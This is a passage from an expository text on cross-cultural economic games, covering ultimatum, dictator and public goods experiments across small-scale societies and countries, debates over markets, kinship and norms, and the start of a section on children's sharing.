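As with students, high offers may just have been a sensible way to avoid refusals. To check, the researchers worked out an income-maximising offer for each society. If the stake is S and a share p(x) of responders would accept an offer of x, a proposer who offers x earns on average

(S − x) × p(x),

and the income-maximising offer is the x that makes this largest. With 10 dollars to split, suppose everyone accepts 4 dollars and two thirds of responders accept 1 dollar. Offering 4 earns 6 × 1 = 6 dollars, and offering 1 earns 9 × 2/3 = 6 dollars, so a proposer who cares only about average earnings has no reason to prefer the larger offer.

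Henrich and colleagues could estimate this offer only in societies where people refused some offers and refused low ones more often. The average offer was higher than the estimate in all of these societies, though in about half of them the gap was too uncertain to be confident about.

Risk aversion might explain the gap. In the example, a proposer who dislikes gambling will prefer a certain 6 dollars to a two-thirds chance of 9. Economists often model this by valuing x dollars at x^ρ, where ρ is below 1 for someone who avoids risk. The researchers calculated how low ρ would have to be in each society to justify the average offer. Among the groups with a real gap to explain, the Shona of Zimbabwe needed the least extreme value, about 0.13. Even at that value, a person would be as happy with 4 cents for certain as with an even chance of 9 dollars. Nobody that averse to risk could farm, because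 harvests are uncertain. The researchers also offered real gambles to the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania. Both groups liked risk, if anything, and their taste for it did not predict their offers.

Pessimism about refusals explains the offers better. Proposers don't know the refusal rates that researchers later compute, and may expect the worst. The researchers redrew their samples at random 1,000 times, calculated the income-maximising offer each time, and treated the spread of results as the range of beliefs a proposer might reasonably hold. In six societies the average offer was just above the one that the most pessimistic of these beliefs justified. The Machiguenga, for example, offered 26% on average, and the most pessimistic belief justified 25%. For the Orma the figures were 43% and 40%. Proposers behaved as if they guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse and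 then offered slightly more.

A selfish player who was pessimistic about refusals could therefore have made many of these offers. But the worst case out of 1,000 assumes a lot of pessimism, and fear of refusal cannot explain gifts in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. The Orma gave 31% in that game, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%, and few or none of them gave nothing, unlike students. The Tsimane gave 86% as much in the dictator game as in the ultimatum game.

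Tsimane responders never refused an offer, so a Tsimane proposer who feared refusal cannot have based that fear on how neighbours actually play. People may carry over into the game their beliefs about what neighbours will put up with in daily life, and such beliefs could easily be learned. Pessimism about refusal therefore competes more with the claim that the proposers were generous than with the claim that they were following local expectations.

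### Markets and cooperation

Once the researchers controlled for group membership, proposers' age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not predict their offers. Group membership accounted for about 12% of the variation in offers among individuals.

To explain the differences between groups, the field researchers ranked their societies on several scales. They did this by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. One scale was the payoff to cooperation, meaning how far people's livelihoods depended on working with others outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga and Tsimane were at the bottom and the whale hunters of Lamalera at the top. The other main scale combined rankings for market integration, settlement size and political complexity, which were too closely related to separate. With both expressed as ranks, the average offer in a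 society, as a percentage of the stake, came out at roughly

26.1 + 2.1 × (payoff to cooperation) + 1.2 × (market integration).

Lamalera's ranks of 7 and 9 give a prediction of 52%, compared with an actual 57%. The Machiguenga's ranks of 1 and 4.5 give a prediction of 34%, compared with an actual 26%.

Together the two scales accounted for 47% of the variance between societies' average offers, a large share for such crude measures. But only about 12% of the variation among individuals lay between groups, so the scales account for only about 6% of the variation among individuals. Henrich and colleagues also acknowledge that the rankings were subjective.

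Market integration predicted offers when the researchers compared societies, but usually not when they compared people within one. In six groups, people who worked for wages offered no more than people who didn't, though among the Orma they did offer more. Tsimane people living near the market town played no differently from those in remote villages. If trading taught individuals to be fair, the people who traded most should have been the fairest. The pattern makes more sense if a norm spreads through a whole community, including members who rarely trade. It makes equal sense if market societies differ from the others in some unmeasured way that affects everyone in them.

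### The second round

The team ran the games again with better measures in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010). The players were 2,148 people from 15 populations. Ten of the populations were new, and five, including the Hadza, the Tsimane and the Au, had played before. The team now measured market integration as the percentage of a household's calories that it bought, averaged over the community. This average ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and in a town in Missouri.

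The stake everywhere was a day's local wage, and people played up to three games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. The third game tests whether bystanders will pay to penalise someone for treating another person badly. Suppose the first player has 100 dollars to divide, gives the second player 10 and keeps 90. A third player has 50 dollars and must decide in advance whether to spend 10 of them to punish that split. If the third player punishes, the first player loses three times that amount, or 30 dollars, and the three go home with 60, 10 and 40 dollars. Otherwise they go home with 90, 10 and 50. A bystander who wants only money never punishes, and a selfish first player who expects that gives nothing.

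Dictator gifts averaged between 26% and 47% across the populations, and market integration accounted for 52% of the variation in those averages. The Au of New Guinea buy only 1% of their food but still make fairly high offers, so the team added a second New Guinea group, the Sursurunga, to see whether the Au were an exception. The Sursurunga, who buy 24% of their food, were also generous. Because New Guinea was now over-represented, the team left out each group in turn and recalculated the 52% figure. It rose to 58% without the Sursurunga and 71% without the Au.

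The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only fifteen data points. The confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.4 to 1.0, so market integration might account for as little as 16% of the variation. Still, the relationship held in all three games, and it held after controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. In the dictator game, people in a community that bought all its food gave about 17 percentage points more of the stake than people in one that bought none. Differences in how well people understood the games had no measurable effect on how they played.

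Fear of punishment does not explain the link between markets and offers in the dictator game. In the other two games, the link did not change when the researchers controlled for each population's average willingness to punish. Proposers in market societies were apparently not just reacting to stricter punishers.

People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers, as measured by the smallest offer a person would let pass without refusing it or paying to punish it. The team's model estimated that the most common minimum was zero in a community of 50 and half the stake in a community of 5,000. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues had predicted something like this, because in a small community everyone hears about a cheat and can decline to help them next time. News of cheating travels less well in a large one, so fairness has to depend more on people who are willing to pay to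 punish. The effect is harder to dismiss as chance because theory predicted it and it appeared in two games. But people stated in advance how they would respond to every possible offer, and laboratory work on public goods games has shown that this format can strongly shape the answers.

The result for religion was weaker. Christians and Muslims offered more than followers of local religions, by about 6 points in the dictator game and 10 in the ultimatum game, but the difference was almost zero in the third-party game. The effect disappeared once the team controlled for continent. About nine in ten players followed a world religion, and the rest were concentrated in a few places, so the team could barely separate the effect of religion from that of region.

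The team interprets the overall pattern as evidence that norms for dealing with strangers developed alongside markets and large communities, and as evidence against the mismatch hypothesis. The correlation between markets and fairness is now fairly well established, but the direction of causation is unclear, since fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade. Determining the direction requires historical evidence, which a single round of games can't provide.

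### Sixteen villages of one people

If norms explain the differences between societies, villages that share a language, customs and ancestry should behave similarly in the games. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace tested this in 2011 among the Pahari Korwa of India. In 16 communities, they ran a public goods game with money and measured how much people took or left when sharing out salt, which is valued locally. Cooperation varied considerably between communities. Lamba and Mace argued that this variation was comparable to what the earlier team had found between whole societies, and attributed it to ecology and demography. Age and the number of people a player invited to a festival were associated with contributions of money, while community size and the number of adult sisters were associated with decisions about salt.

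They also argued that researchers who mostly sample one community in each society cannot tell differences between cultures from differences between villages.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* (2012) that they had sampled several communities in 8 of their 15 original sites and in 11 of the 16 second-round sites. They then split up the variation in the second-round data, first published in 2006.

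| Measure | Variation across sites | Variation across communities within sites |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator offers | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Third-party game offers | 10% | 4.3% |
| Smallest acceptable offer, ultimatum game | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Smallest acceptable offer, third-party game | 37.9% | 2.8% |

Lamba and Mace found that differences between communities accounted for 4% of the variation in money contributions, and compared this with the 12% between societies in the first round of ultimatum games. As the reply points out, 4% is not close to 12%. It is about what one would expect from the right-hand column.

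The reply has the stronger numbers, but those in the right-hand column are less reliable than they look. The second round covered only 34 communities in 16 sites, and a site with one community provides no evidence about variation between communities. A longer online version of the reply, *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (2012), reports that differences between Tsimane villages accounted for 13% of the variation in ultimatum offers and 27% in public goods contributions. It cites these figures to show that the public goods game produces more variation than the ultimatum game, which makes Lamba and Mace's 4% look even smaller. But 13% is also as large as the share accounted for by differences between all the societies in the first round, so villages within one society can apparently differ as much as societies do.

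The two sides also disagree about what would count as evidence. Lamba and Mace took a link between cooperation and local conditions as evidence against the role of norms. The team answered that people weigh norms alongside self-interest and family ties, and that norms can change in response to the environment. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a correlation between fairness and almost any feature of a society is then compatible with a cultural explanation. The team makes a stronger objection when it notes that Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables, found different ones for money and for salt, and had no theory to explain why sisters should matter for one and not the other.

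Neither design can show why people behave as they do. Villages that share a language may still have their own norms, so differences among the Pahari Korwa aren't evidence against a cultural explanation. Comparing societies on different continents can't establish one either, because they differ in climate, wealth, government and ancestry as well as in norms. Splitting up the variation shows where people differ, but to show why, researchers would have to observe behaviour changing while the surroundings stay the same, or persisting while the surroundings change.

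In 1982 Zimbabwe created new villages for Shona families from several older communities. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* analyses ultimatum games that Abigail Barr ran seventeen years later in 14 of the new villages and six traditional ones nearby. The people shared a language and a history, but the resettled villagers had fewer relatives around them. They offered 45% of the stake on average, against 41% in the traditional villages. A change in neighbours may therefore shift behaviour within a generation, but the difference here was small, and families who were willing to move may have differed from those who stayed.

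*Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* examines the demographic account on a larger scale, with 720 people in 36 villages that differ in how many women move away from home. Who moves at marriage affects how many relatives a person has nearby, which could affect cooperation even without a norm of fairness. But rules about who moves at marriage are also customs, so a demographic cause of cooperation may itself have a cultural cause.

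Differences this large can also occur within one city. In *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011) ran dictator games in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne that were similar in most ways except wealth. Residents of the affluent neighbourhood gave away close to half of the stake, and residents of the deprived one about a tenth. That gap is wider than the one between the most and least generous of the 15 populations in the 2010 study. Poverty might reduce giving directly, or the two neighbourhoods might have different ideas of what a stranger is owed. Either way, a society may be the wrong unit of measurement.

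### What a gift in the game stands for

The Tsimane have been studied more closely than most small-scale societies. In *Culture Sometimes Matters*, Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008) found that gifts in the dictator game differed by village, even after they allowed for other differences between people. Residents also knew which villages were generous. Yet the paper concludes that the gifts probably reflect what people expect of one another locally, rather than stable differences in ideas of fairness. This only partly supports the cultural explanation, because a person who gives only to meet expectations has not internalised the norm and may stop giving as soon as the expectations change.

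In a companion study, *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking (2008) compared Tsimane players' giving in several games with how much they shared food, visited, provided beer, joined in work and contributed to a feast. They found no robust correlation. This need not conflict with the 2005 finding that play often resembles daily life, because that finding came from comparing whole societies, while this study compared individuals within one. Sharing whales evenly could explain why Lamalera's whalers split money evenly, even though Tsimane who shared more in daily life did not reliably give more in anonymous games.

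The anonymity of the games may partly explain why cooperation in them can differ from everyday cooperation. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016) used games redesigned so that players knew who would receive what, as they would in camp, and found that cooperation in the games matched everyday cooperation. Where people almost never deal with strangers, being asked to give to an unidentified person is strange, and their response may reveal little about how they treat people they know.

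Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues lived among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda and saw people share food, water and clothing daily (*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, 2020). The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe that spirits of the land bring misfortune to the stingy. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull had described them as loveless and mean in *The Mountain People* (1972), and readers from Margaret Mead to Richard Dawkins took them as proof that a culture could be entirely selfish. Turnbull did his fieldwork during a severe famine, and Townsend and colleagues argue that he saw starving people lose the ability to cooperate and mistook this for their culture.

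They also had 120 Ik adults play dictator games for about a day's wage, with 30 people in each of four versions. In the plain version people gave 23% on average. Telling them that the recipient was in need made no significant difference, and neither did asking them beforehand about the spirits, but doing both raised giving. Townsend and colleagues interpret this as the two beliefs working in combination. That is possible, but a player from any society who has just been asked whether spirits punish people who don't share, and is then told that the recipient is needy, could easily guess what the experimenter has in mind.

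Their claim that the Ik give about as much as other peoples also depends on a loose standard. The Ik gave 12 percentage points less than the 35% average across 17 comparable studies. They count as typical because the researchers calculated that a new study could be expected to fall anywhere between 19% and 52%, a range that would include even the Machiguenga's ultimatum offers. The games do rule out a culture of pure selfishness. The fieldwork also bears on every study in this section, because visitors in 1966 and 2016 would have reported two different cultures when the main thing that had changed was whether people had enough to eat.

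María Jiménez-Buedo (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. The philosopher Francesco Guala had likened the ultimatum game to a thermometer that researchers can carry from place to place to measure people's sensitivity to norms. Jiménez-Buedo replies that scientists made thermometers reliable by refining the instrument and the concept of temperature together, over many rounds of correction. Experimenters have done nothing similar with these games. They call a dictator's gift generosity, altruism, fairness or obedience to a norm, depending on the study, and often leave the term undefined. Without a definition, she argues, a comparison between populations shows only that one group gave more than another in that game.

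Her argument doesn't undermine the correlation between markets and offers, which has now been observed twice. It does weaken the inference from "people in market societies offer more" to "people in market societies are fairer". Comparing cultures also requires the game to measure the same thing in each one, and the evidence from New Guinea and Peru shows that it doesn't always do so. If a Machiguenga responder sees a game of luck and an Au responder sees a gift that creates an obligation, their decisions aren't directly comparable, even though both heard the same rules.

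Differences in how people interpret the game are a problem for anyone who wants a universal scale of fairness. They are much less of a problem for the cultural explanation, in which they are part of the effect. But researchers then need to know how people understood the game before they can interpret the offers, and interviews after the game, which can uncover this, were thorough in only some of the 15 societies.

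## Comparisons between countries and the influence of history

Experimenters who compare countries can recruit many more players than anthropologists can find in a village, and give them all the same instructions. But they have less chance to ask each player what they thought the game was about. Countries also have long written records, so researchers can look for causes of today's behaviour in events from centuries ago.

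### Punishing the generous

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had students in 16 cities across 15 countries play the same public goods game in groups of four. The game had an extra stage in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the students came from the upper or middle class, which made the students in different cities more alike than samples of ordinary citizens would have been.

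In the earlier example, where each player starts with 20 dollars, three givers end with 30 dollars each and a free-rider with 50. Suppose each dollar spent on punishment takes 3 dollars from its target. If each giver spends 2 dollars punishing the free-rider, the free-rider drops to 32, less than the 40 they would have had by giving everything. If the free-rider then spends 4 dollars punishing one of the givers, that giver ends with 16 dollars, less than they started with, and has a good reason to give less next time.

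Punishing a free-rider can pay off in later rounds if the free-rider starts giving. Punishing someone who gave more than you did, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, is harder to explain because it costs you money now and discourages gifts you profit from.

In Boston, Melbourne, Nottingham, Copenhagen, Bonn, Zurich, St Gallen and Chengdu, players mostly punished free-riders, and earnings rose over the rounds. In some of the other cities, players punished high contributors as much as low ones. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to punish people more generous than themselves. In some cities, this antisocial punishment cancelled the gain in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. The results from Chengdu suggest that the difference is not simply between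 the West and everywhere else. Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found weak norms of civic cooperation and where the rule of law was weak.

The punishment of givers in Athens is hard to explain if people everywhere are born with the same taste for fairness, because that taste predicts only the punishment of free-riders. The results are weaker evidence for any particular cause of the differences between cities, since there are only 16 cities and they differ in wealth, trust and government as well as in norms. *Punishment*, a review, describes a meta-analysis of 18 societies in which the option to punish raised cooperation more in wealthier, more trusting societies. The meta-analysis also found signs that experiments where punishment worked were more likely to be published. Most laboratory studies that found a benefit from punishment prevented its targets from retaliating.

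The direction of cause is uncertain too, but antisocial punishment more likely reduced cooperation in some cities than resulted from low cooperation. If students there punished the generous because generosity was unusual and unusual behaviour annoys people, antisocial punishment should fall as cooperation becomes more common. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment that varied how common cooperation was and found that antisocial punishment rose when cooperation was common.

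Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the standard public goods game, antisocial punishment damaged cooperation, as Herrmann and colleagues had found. In the other game, where the smallest contribution determined what the whole group got, punishment raised contributions substantially and players punished less. If Southern Europeans simply disliked generous people, this should have damaged cooperation in both games. It seems more likely that people have different rules for different kinds of joint effort.

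### A game in 125 countries

Students are a small and unusual part of any country's population. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk therefore added a game to the 2021 and 2022 Gallup World Poll, which interviews nationally representative samples. *Homo cooperans* (2026), published in *Science*, analyses the choices of 101,123 people in 125 countries.

Each person was paired with an unknown person from the same country and chose between two options. The table shows the American version.

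| A player's own earnings | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $70, and $400 goes to fight global warming | $70 |
| Player defects | $100 | $100 |

Across the world, 69% chose the 70 dollars. When interviewers asked how many of 100 compatriots would do the same, the average answer was 47. *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate* (University of Bonn, 2026) reports that people were too pessimistic about their compatriots in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86% cooperated, but people expected about 48% to.

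People cooperated more if their answers indicated that they expected others to cooperate, thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, or were more altruistic, patient or willing to take risks. More educated people also cooperated more. Age and sex made no difference on the global average.

The 69% probably overestimates how many people would really give up 30 dollars. In the 114 countries where the researchers could offer real payments, they planned to pick one country at random and pay a tenth of its participants. A player's chance of getting the money was therefore about 1 in 1,140, and cooperating cost less than 3 cents on average. In the other 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. Participants told their choice to an interviewer, by telephone or face to face, after answering questions about global warming, and many would find it easier to name the public-spirited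 option. Taking part was also voluntary, and the analysis leaves out more than a fifth of the 129,902 people in the survey. If the people who declined to play were more selfish than the rest, their absence also raised the figure.

### What the climate donation changes

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting takes money from the other player, and two selfish players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this game, a player's earnings do not depend on what the partner does, so two players who want only money face no dilemma. Each earns 100 dollars by defecting, the most either could get.

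For someone who cares about the climate, the game is different again. Suppose a player values each dollar donated at v dollars of their own money, and thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating costs 30 dollars for certain and brings a donation worth 400 × v with probability p, so it is worthwhile if

400 × v × p > 30.

A player who is certain that the partner will cooperate needs to value a donated dollar at only 7.5 cents to prefer cooperating. One who expects 47% of people to cooperate needs to value it at 16 cents. For a player who values it at 20 cents, mutual cooperation is worth 70 + 80 = 150 dollars, so cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, because giving up 30 dollars would not produce a donation. The game then has two stable outcomes, like the flat in which both flatmates do their share or both shirk.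 Nobody can free-ride, because defecting stops the donation.

This affects how we interpret the predictors. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone who cooperates only when they expect others to is following something like a rule of reciprocity. Here, the same behavior can come from weighing one's own payoff against the value one places on donations. A player who values a donated dollar at 12 cents should defect if they expect 47% cooperation and cooperate if they expect 69%, even if they don't care about reciprocity or norms.

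The same formula might explain part of a finding that the researchers attribute to culture. Expectations had a very large effect on people's choices in Finland and a much smaller one in Egypt. In the formula, the effect of p is proportional to v, so expectations will matter less wherever people care less about the donation or doubt that the money will do any good.

The other questions are also close to the choice they predict. The replication instructions by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026) give the exact wording. The item on norms asks whether people in the respondent's country should try to fight global warming, so it records the respondent's own opinion, not what group members expect of one another. The "preference for common good" item asks whether the respondent would give 1% of household income every month to fight global warming, so it would be odd if the answer didn't predict the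 choice.

One experiment does show cause and effect. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the respondents that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem. These respondents expected more cooperation and cooperated more themselves, though SAFE describes the increase as modest in *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026). Because the respondents were chosen at random, the message caused the change. But besides making people more optimistic about their compatriots, it might have made the climate seem more important or hinted at the answer the interviewer wanted.

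### How much countries differ

An earlier paper, *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), compared countries using a random half of the same sample. Cooperation ranged from 28% in Egypt to about 92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, and exceeded half in 121 countries. Countries typically differed from the average by about 12 percentage points (the standard deviation), four times what chance alone would produce. The more two countries differed in their answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, family, politics and other topics, the more they tended to differ in cooperation.

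Countries where people cooperated one standard deviation more had, on average, 93% higher income per head, or 21% higher after the researchers controlled for continent, climate, geography and genetic diversity. The researchers suggest that cooperation may make countries richer, but their design makes it plausible too that higher income makes people cooperate more. They set amounts that would buy about the same in every country, so giving up 30 dollars cost people in poor countries a much larger share of their income. Experimenters in the small-scale societies avoided this problem by setting the stake at a day's local wage.

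Other evidence helps to show whether the climate game measures a general willingness to cooperate or mostly concern about the climate. In countries that cooperated more in the game, more people had a COVID-19 vaccination and more gave blood. Other games give weaker support for a general willingness to cooperate. A team led by Angelo Romano had run an ordinary prisoner's dilemma online with about 18,000 people in 42 countries. The climate game's national scores were positively related to theirs, but accounted for only 9% of the variation. Across the 13 countries that the climate game shared with the study of antisocial punishment, the relationship was positive but not statistically significant. It was significant when Andre and colleagues used only young, educated respondents, who were more like Herrmann's students.

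A third set of results showed no relationship at all. Giuliana Spadaro and co-workers pooled more than 1,500 cooperation studies dating back to 1958 and found no significant differences between societies. Andre and colleagues point out that those studies used many different procedures, that 85% involved students and that 80% took place in the West. This is a reasonable explanation, since the pooled scores didn't match Romano's results either. But the pooled studies are also the only ones in which hundreds of independent teams, rather than one, decided how to run the game. Anyone who says that societies differ widely in cooperation has to explain why the pooled studies don't show those differences.

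### Guilt and being watched

An audience should make people behave better if they are protecting their reputation, but not if they have internalised the norm. Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, tested both ideas in dictator games with 7,978 people. To test for shame, they varied whether strangers could observe the choice, and to test for guilt, how much dictators knew about how their choice would affect the other person.

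For example, suppose a dictator can take 6 dollars or 5, and one of the options leaves the other player with almost nothing. In one version, the dictator sees which option does that. In the other, the dictator can choose whether to find out. A dictator who cares what the other player gets will look, but one who mainly wants to avoid guilt may prefer to take the 6 dollars and not know.

Across countries, people were more generous when they had the information than when they could avoid it, and some chose to stay ignorant. Being observed by strangers made almost no difference. People who were more prone to guilt than shame responded more strongly to the information, but people in countries where guilt was more important than shame did not.

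The result supports the idea that people have internalized the norm, since they did not need an audience to follow it. It also shows that many people stop following the norm when they can avoid learning the facts that would make it apply. The test of reputation covers only strangers, whom most people can safely ignore. Shame in front of relatives or neighbours might work quite differently.

### Gossip, revenge and honour

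Societies also differ in how they get people to cooperate in daily life. *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) contrasts Pashtun tribes, whose moral code requires violent revenge for dishonesty, with Chinese clans, which historically excluded cheats from future dealings, and Quechua farmers, who relied on rules of mutual obligation.

Otto's model shows how these methods can stand in for one another. In a simplified version, someone who deals honestly earns r in each round. A cheat takes 1 at once, loses P of it to the victim's revenge, and with probability g finds that word has spread and nobody will deal with them again. Earnings one round later are worth β times as much as earnings now. Honest dealing is then worth r / (1 − β) in total, and cheating once is worth

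(1 − P) + β × (1 − g) × r / (1 − β).

Honesty is the better choice once r is at least

(1 − P) × (1 − β) / (1 − β × (1 − g)).

If β is 0.9 and there is no gossip or revenge, r must be 1, meaning honesty has to yield as much in every round as cheating yields once. If word spreads half the time, r only needs to be 0.18. If revenge also destroys half of what the cheat took, r only needs to be 0.09.

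The model does not explain why anyone gossips or takes revenge, which is the harder problem. A victim already knows who the cheat is and gains nothing by telling others, and taking revenge leaves the victim worse off than walking away. Otto argues that shared beliefs determine whether people will gossip or take revenge despite this. The model predicts more reliance on reputation where people are impatient, have strong two-way ties and think that moral duties apply only within the group. It predicts more revenge where people plan further ahead, rely less on two-way ties and believe that a person who is insulted loses honour until they answer the insult.

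Otto tested these predictions on 128 preindustrial societies and on surveys covering 272 regions in 46 countries, and found strong support in both. The main difficulty is that enforcement could shape beliefs as easily as beliefs shape enforcement. People who live where revenge is common, for example, may well come to value honour. Another difficulty is that Otto inferred the beliefs of the preindustrial societies from folklore, which may be a poor record of what people expected of their neighbours.

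Honour might help to explain antisocial punishment, since a free-rider from a society that values honour may feel obliged to retaliate when fined. But valuing honour does not imply cooperating less. Jin, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*, recruited 3,371 people online and asked how highly people in their society value honour. Where people thought it was highly valued, players competed harder in a contest game and also contributed more in a cooperative one.

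In the cooperative game, two players had 10 units each. If their combined contributions reached 12 units, each received 10 units, and if they reached 16, each received 15. If both contribute 8 units, both end with 17, and neither can do better by giving less. If neither contributes, both end with 10, and neither can gain by contributing alone, because one player's 10 units fall short of 12. As in the climate game for people who value the donation, players do well to cooperate if they trust the other to do the same.

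Egyptians put in 67% of their units in the two-player game, the second-highest share of the 13 societies and more than Americans or Britons (both 61%). Yet Egypt was the least cooperative of the 125 countries in the climate game. Sampling may account for part of the contrast, since one study recruited through online panels and the other used representative samples. But a country's rank on "cooperation" clearly depends a good deal on who receives the benefits, which were shared by the two players in the first game and by the whole world in the climate game.

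### Tight families and the medieval Church

Two separate studies in 2019, one by the economist Benjamin Enke and one by Jonathan Schulz with co-workers including Henrich, linked cooperation with strangers to the way people's ancestors organised their families. In societies with tight kinship, people rely on large extended families, cooperate closely with relatives and distrust outsiders. Where kinship is loose, people have to deal with strangers more often, so rules for treating them well become more useful.

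The medieval Western Church is relevant to the argument because it banned marriage between cousins. Families had to look for partners outside the family, and over many generations the large kin groups loosened. The Church also taught that moral rules apply to everyone. The Eastern Church taught much the same and also banned cousin marriage, but enforced the ban less strictly, so the hypothesis predicts a weaker effect there.

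Before the climate game, researchers could test the link between kinship and cooperation for money in only the 15 countries where students had played the game with punishment. Andre and colleagues tested it in more than 120. Countries one standard deviation higher on an index of historical kinship tightness had cooperation rates about 6 points lower. One standard deviation more exposure to the Western Church was associated with a rate about 6 points higher. For the Eastern Church the difference was about 3 points, and the hypothesis predicts that it should be smaller.

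These figures come from comparing one factor at a time, without controlling for anything else. Exposure to the Western Church is concentrated in Western Europe and in countries that Europeans settled, which are also richer and better governed. Rule of law predicts cooperation almost as well as kinship does, and past infectious disease predicts it slightly better than kinship. Where past infectious disease was one standard deviation higher, cooperation was about 7 points lower. This fits a rival theory that people kept to their own group to avoid infection, which would make local ecology the deeper cause. Andre and colleagues do not claim to show that any of these factors caused the differences, and they expect that many of them developed together.

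Schulz and his co-workers also compared regions within Europe, which removes some of the differences between continents. But the Church did not expand at random, and it may have arrived early in places where rulers, towns and trade were already loosening family ties.

People don't treat all strangers alike, although the kinship hypothesis also assumes that they do. In Romano's 42 countries, people cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, and the difference was similar almost everywhere. Psychologists at the University of Cologne compared how people in 25 nations share with people from other countries. Participants shared more with people from nations that were culturally more similar to their own or had similar national stereotypes, the German science news service idw reports in *People like to share* (2026). The climate game paired people only with compatriots, so a country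 could score well if its citizens think of one another as one large group, even if they have no particular rule about outsiders.

### Do markets teach fairness?

Markets raise the same difficulty, because the correlation between trade and fair offers in small-scale societies doesn't show which came first. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) describes how trade could come first. People who often trade with strangers may learn the local rules for doing so and eventually follow them for their own sake.

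Country data add little evidence about the link between market experience and cooperation. Andre and colleagues found that countries one standard deviation more cooperative had more foreign trade, by 14% of national income, but cooperation accounted for only 8% of the variation in trade. Foreign trade is also a poor measure of market experience, because a small country can import most of what it uses while many of its villagers rarely deal with strangers.

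In 2023, Enke studied whether markets foster a morality that applies to everyone, and Otto cites the study as evidence that they do. Enke compared the folklore of preindustrial peoples and looked for differences in their markets that came from something other than their morals, such as how close they lived to old trade routes. This makes it less likely that fair-minded peoples simply built more markets. But missionaries, soldiers and foreign ideas also travel along trade routes, and any of these could have changed the stories people told.

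Hruschka and Henrich's account of the Iban of Borneo shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In the nineteenth century the Iban took heads from neighbouring peoples to cure the sick and make their communities prosper, though taking the head of a fellow group member was a crime comparable to incest. Today they work for wages alongside members of groups they once fought. In between, governments banned head-hunting by force, many Iban converted to Christianity or Islam, children went to school, and people came to see themselves as Malaysians. Their conduct towards outsiders changed greatly within a few generations, and markets are only one possible reason.

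### Migrants and very old differences

Comparing migrants from different countries who now live in the same one holds their current laws and surroundings constant. The migrants should behave alike if only those surroundings matter, but still differ if they learned norms in the countries where they grew up.

Andre and colleagues compared groups of migrants from 106 countries of birth within each host country. They measured how long ago the groups' ancestors separated by combining the genetic and linguistic distances between the populations. Each additional standard deviation of ancestral distance was associated with a further difference of 1.5 percentage points in cooperation rates, with an uncertainty range of about 0.1 to 2.9. The corresponding figure between whole countries was 2.5 points.

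The migrant result is probably the best evidence that people carry some influence from their home country, since everyone in a comparison faces the same laws, police and prices in the host country. But the effect is small compared with the 12 points by which a typical country differs from the average. Some groups had as few as five people, and emigrants are not a random sample of their home country's population. Migrants from distant countries may also end up in different jobs and neighbourhoods or face more hostility, so their surroundings may be quite different even within one city.

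The traits that migrants bring with them could also be genetic. Parents pass on genes, language and customs together, so ancestral distance measures all three. Hruschka and Henrich describe an earlier study that tried to show a genetic cause. It found that collectivist nations have more carriers of one variant of a gene that affects serotonin. A later reanalysis showed that migration, with random changes in both genes and culture, could produce the same pattern even if the gene had no effect on collectivism.

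The speed of a change is another clue to its cause. Genetic change takes many generations, but people can learn new rules within a lifetime, and can change how they treat outsiders within minutes of being reminded of danger. The Iban changed far too quickly for genes to be the explanation. A slower cultural process would show up among migrants' children, who grow up under the host country's laws but learn partly from their parents. The comparison by country of birth can't test this, because the migrants may be keeping habits they learned before they moved.

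## How children and adults learn norms

Children are still learning the norms of their society, so researchers can look for the age at which people from different societies begin to behave differently. If children just become fairer as they mature, those in every society should change in the same direction. If they learn local norms, young children should behave similarly across societies and become more like the adults around them as they grow up.

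### When children start to differ

*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports on a simplified dictator game played by 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17. The participants came from eight populations, including Hadza foragers, the Shuar of Ecuador, people on the Pacific island of Tanna, and residents of Berlin, Phoenix and Pune.

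Each player chose between two trays. One held a token for the player and a token for an absent, anonymous peer. The other held two tokens for the player and none for the peer, so players who shared got half as many tokens. Children swapped their tokens for things like sweets and stickers, and adults usually got money.

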